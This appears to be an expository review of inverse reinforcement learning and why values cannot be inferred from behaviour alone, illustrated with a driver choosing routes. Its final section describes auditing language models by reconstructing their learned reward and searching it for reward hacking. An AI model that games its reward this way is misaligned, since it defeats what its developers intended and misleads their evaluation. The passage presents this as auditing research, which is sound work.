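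Observing more trips can rule out some of these explanations. A driver who finds a sensible detour when B–C closes is not simply repeating one route. But the maximiser with reversed costs makes the same choices as the minimiser on every map, so testing the driver on replanning or held-out tasks can't distinguish them.

If a machine has to choose the driver's route from A to D, the best choice depends on which explanation is right. If the driver wants to minimise the hidden costs, the machine should choose A–B–C–D, which has a hidden cost of 3. If the driver wants to minimise the reversed costs but is bad at it, the machine should choose A–B–D, which has a hidden cost of 5. If the driver acts from habit and cares about none of the roads, any route will do.

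### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann turn this into a general argument. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planning method that turns any reward function into a policy. The planning method includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planning method turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planning method that ignores the reward and always produces the given policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. Observing the agent in more environments can remove other kinds of ambiguity, but not necessarily this one.

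A cautious machine can't avoid the problem by choosing a safe policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result that, for any policy, some reward function makes that policy's regret at least half the worst possible. On the trip to D, the machine could compromise by taking A–C–D, which has a hidden cost of 4. Its regret would then be 1 whether the true costs are the hidden ones or their reverse, which is half the worst possible regret of 2.

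It is natural to prefer the simplest explanation, since it seems contrived to suppose that a driver always does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair.

1. Any pair that explains the behaviour also provides a program for producing it, which is to run p on R. A program for the behaviour therefore needs to be hardly longer than the simplest explanation.
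2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behaviour into a complete explanation. One way is to add "and the agent cares about nothing". Another is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each state and 0 to everything else, and to say that the agent takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These empty explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

This works even when the behaviour is highly regular. The shortest description of the driver's routes might well be "take the cheapest route under these five costs". The habit explanation can use that description instead of a long list of trips. Under this explanation, the driver takes whatever routes the calculation gives and cares about none of them.

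Similarly, the reversed pair is about as simple as the true explanation, because changing the sign of the reward and adding an instruction to minimise it takes very little extra code.

Both results assume a programming language that can express such small changes briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation of a person is much more complex than the empty ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this conjecture is wrong, the true explanation might be as simple as the empty ones, but simplicity would still give no reason to prefer it to its reverse.

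A driver who maximises negative costs does the same sums and takes the same roads as one who minimises positive costs, so the reversed explanation may be only the original in different words. I think this is right about the driver but not about a machine trying to help, which must decide whether to give the driver more or less of what the driver chooses. The sensible answer is "more", but it assumes that people usually choose what they value, which the routes don't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

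Economists have a similar problem when they judge whether to restrict people's choices. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes a severe difficulty in using choice data to separate preferences from departures from rationality. Suppose 60% of patients would do better with treatment A and 40% with treatment B, and 60% pick A when free to choose. Everyone may have chosen correctly, or the 40% who chose B may all have needed A, in which case only 20% of patients chose correctly. Requiring everyone to take A would give 60% the better treatment, which is worse than free choice in the first case and better in the second, but the totals are the same in both.

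### Assuming a particular kind of agent

In practice, observers add an assumption about how the agent chooses. Assuming that every plan is optimal rules out both an agent that maximises its costs and one that acts out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they express a view of what behaviour is reasonable and cannot come from observation alone. They think the next step is to find a small set of these assumptions.

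Assuming competence seems reasonable for drivers on familiar roads, but it is less safe for choices that people find hard. Suppose a short-sighted driver going from A to C looks only at the next road, and that A–B, B–C and A–C really cost 1, 4 and 3. The driver takes A–B because it costs less than A–C, then continues to C, for a total cost of 5 instead of 3. An observer who assumes the driver is optimal wrongly concludes that A–C costs at least as much as the other two roads together. One who knows the driver is short-sighted concludes only that A–B costs no more than A–C, which is true.

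*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations of random decision problems and a driving task. The inferred reward was much less accurate when the observer assumed the standard noisy choice model for an agent that was irrational in a different way. In many cases, knowing the right type of irrationality was enough for a much better inference, even when the observer assumed the wrong strength.

Observers can also try to learn an agent's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers short-sightedness or a particular pattern of impatience alongside preferences. This works because the researchers list the possible biases in advance and leave out the possibility that the agent wants the opposite of what it pursues. A more open approach learns the bias from demonstrations on several similar tasks, but *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human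 Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that the researchers who tried this concluded it is difficult without prior knowledge. Most such work also assumes that people's behaviour is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops this assumption, since a person who is still learning a task may start to act differently even if their preferences stay the same.

Limited attention and missing information can also look like preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to estimate what drivers fail to notice. For comparison, it fits a model that assumes unlimited attention and can add a bonus for driving over ice, particularly between traffic cones. Such a bonus might reproduce the routes of a driver who doesn't like ice but missed it while watching the cones.

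The record may also lack something the agent knew, such as a radio report that an accident had blocked A–C. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information could be missing in this way, using navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question from rewards to beliefs, examining which actions an AI system might take when several models of the world fit its past behaviour.

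### How wrong the assumption can be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so we need to know how much error is tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for three standard models, assuming perfect data. They call a model robust to an error if the learned reward is still equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

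| The observer assumes that the agent | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None; not guaranteed even without errors |
| Prefers better actions, with probabilities given by an exponential formula | Any, if the best actions in each state are always the most likely | Only a wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus variety | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

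The exponential model in the second row is the safest of the three. Suppose a driver takes the better route on 60% of trips, however large the difference in cost. An observer who uses the exponential formula with β = 1 will estimate the difference as log 1.5 ≈ 0.4. This may be far too small, but the observer still learns which route is better. Predicting the driver's choice after a road closure can also require the sizes of the differences, which the model may get wrong.

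None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about what actions do. For example, someone may take £60 today over £100 in a year because they are impatient. An observer who assumes they are patient will conclude that they value £60 more than £100, and might choose £60 for them even when both are available today. Skalse and Abate were surprised by this result because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. They add that the result concerns exact equivalence, so a small error in the discount factor presumably makes the learned reward only slightly wrong.

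Hong and colleagues study the size of the error directly. They first prove a theorem about agents with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any finite set of demonstrations, a human could exist who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions recorded, and Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

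They then prove a more encouraging result for agents whose behaviour responds smoothly to reward. If θ̂ is the inferred reward and θ the true one, then on average

‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/k) × D,

where D measures how much the assumed and true behaviour differ, and k measures how sharply the behaviour depends on the reward. The condition is roughly that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Under this condition, better models of people give a better limit on the error in the inferred reward.

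In their experiments with simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game called Lunar Lander, small biases also led to small errors. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The closer the assumed model was to the players' behaviour, the more accurate the inferences about where they were trying to land. This is good evidence that improving the model helps, but each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, while a person's values have many more.

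Hong and colleagues' result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because D compares the model with the person under the person's true reward. If the driver were a maximiser with reversed costs, the observer's minimiser model would fit every trip, but D would be large. The observer can't tell from behaviour alone that D is small, and so needs some other reason to trust the model.

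*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar condition. It shows that a reward learned from a slightly mistaken expert transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, provided that one reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in all of them. Someone slightly wrong about the aim of a task can meet this condition, but the short-sighted driver probably can't, because the costs that explain the driver's mistakes change from map to map. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the model of behaviour is wrong, the calculation still gives a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

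### Asking people, and how people judge each other

The observer can also ask the driver. At Dow, researchers corrected two conclusions they had drawn from learned weights, based on a planner's answers. A driver who says "I hate the direct road" makes the habit explanation much less plausible. But the answer is also behaviour, and a driver who always says the opposite of the truth could give the same one. To rule this out, the observer must assume that people usually describe their own preferences honestly and correctly, which seems easier to accept than assuming that all their choices are optimal.

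An agent's account of its own values isn't always true, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. But answers can also provide information that costs leave out. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a list of preferences can't easily represent reasons, such as valuing honesty because it enables trust. A driver may avoid A–C because it passes a school, and would stop avoiding it during the holidays. An observer could predict that change from the driver's reason, but not from the learned cost alone.

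People constantly infer each other's aims and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone.

Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about what those assumptions are in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*. They modelled an embodied agent that moves blocks or crosses platforms under realistic physics. The agent's plans follow the exponential choice model, with the total kinetic energy of its movements as the cost. They compared the model's answers with those of 60 people in each of three experiments.

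In one experiment, participants saw an agent's first move and judged which of two block arrangements it intended to build, or saw the finished arrangement and judged which first move had led to it. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.88. The correlation was 0.93 for judging whether an agent had used one hand or two, and 0.91 for judging how difficult a row of platforms would be to cross. The model matched people better than simple rules, a vision-language model, and a version of the model without physical simulation.

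These results suggest that people expect others to avoid unnecessary effort, much as the observer on the map does. But the experiments measure agreement with people's judgements, not whether they are correct, so they can't show that this assumption is true. They also don't test whether people can infer unknown costs. Shah and colleagues chose the cost themselves, and the model still beat its rivals when they used the number of actions as the cost instead. People's judgements about goals therefore seem compatible with several costs.

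### Recovering the objectives of language models

A few researchers have begun to apply the same methods to trained language models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) says that rewards learned from people's ratings are opaque and that this is a safety problem. It suggests examining these rewards with inverse reinforcement learning, possibly using models of human thinking as a benchmark.

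*IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective that a language model has implicitly learned, and notes that few others have used this method to audit models after training. It then searches the reconstructed reward for features linked to reward hacking, earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend. The reconstruction is still inferred from the model's behaviour, so it depends on an assumption about how the model chooses its answers.

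Researchers can, however, run a language model on any number of invented situations, inspect its internal calculations, and compare the reconstructed reward with the one used in training, none of which they can do with a driver. They might not be able to tell from a model's answers alone whether it weighs up outcomes or repeats learned responses, but its internal calculations could help. A match with the training reward would be weaker evidence, because a model can learn to produce highly rated answers without pursuing high ratings.
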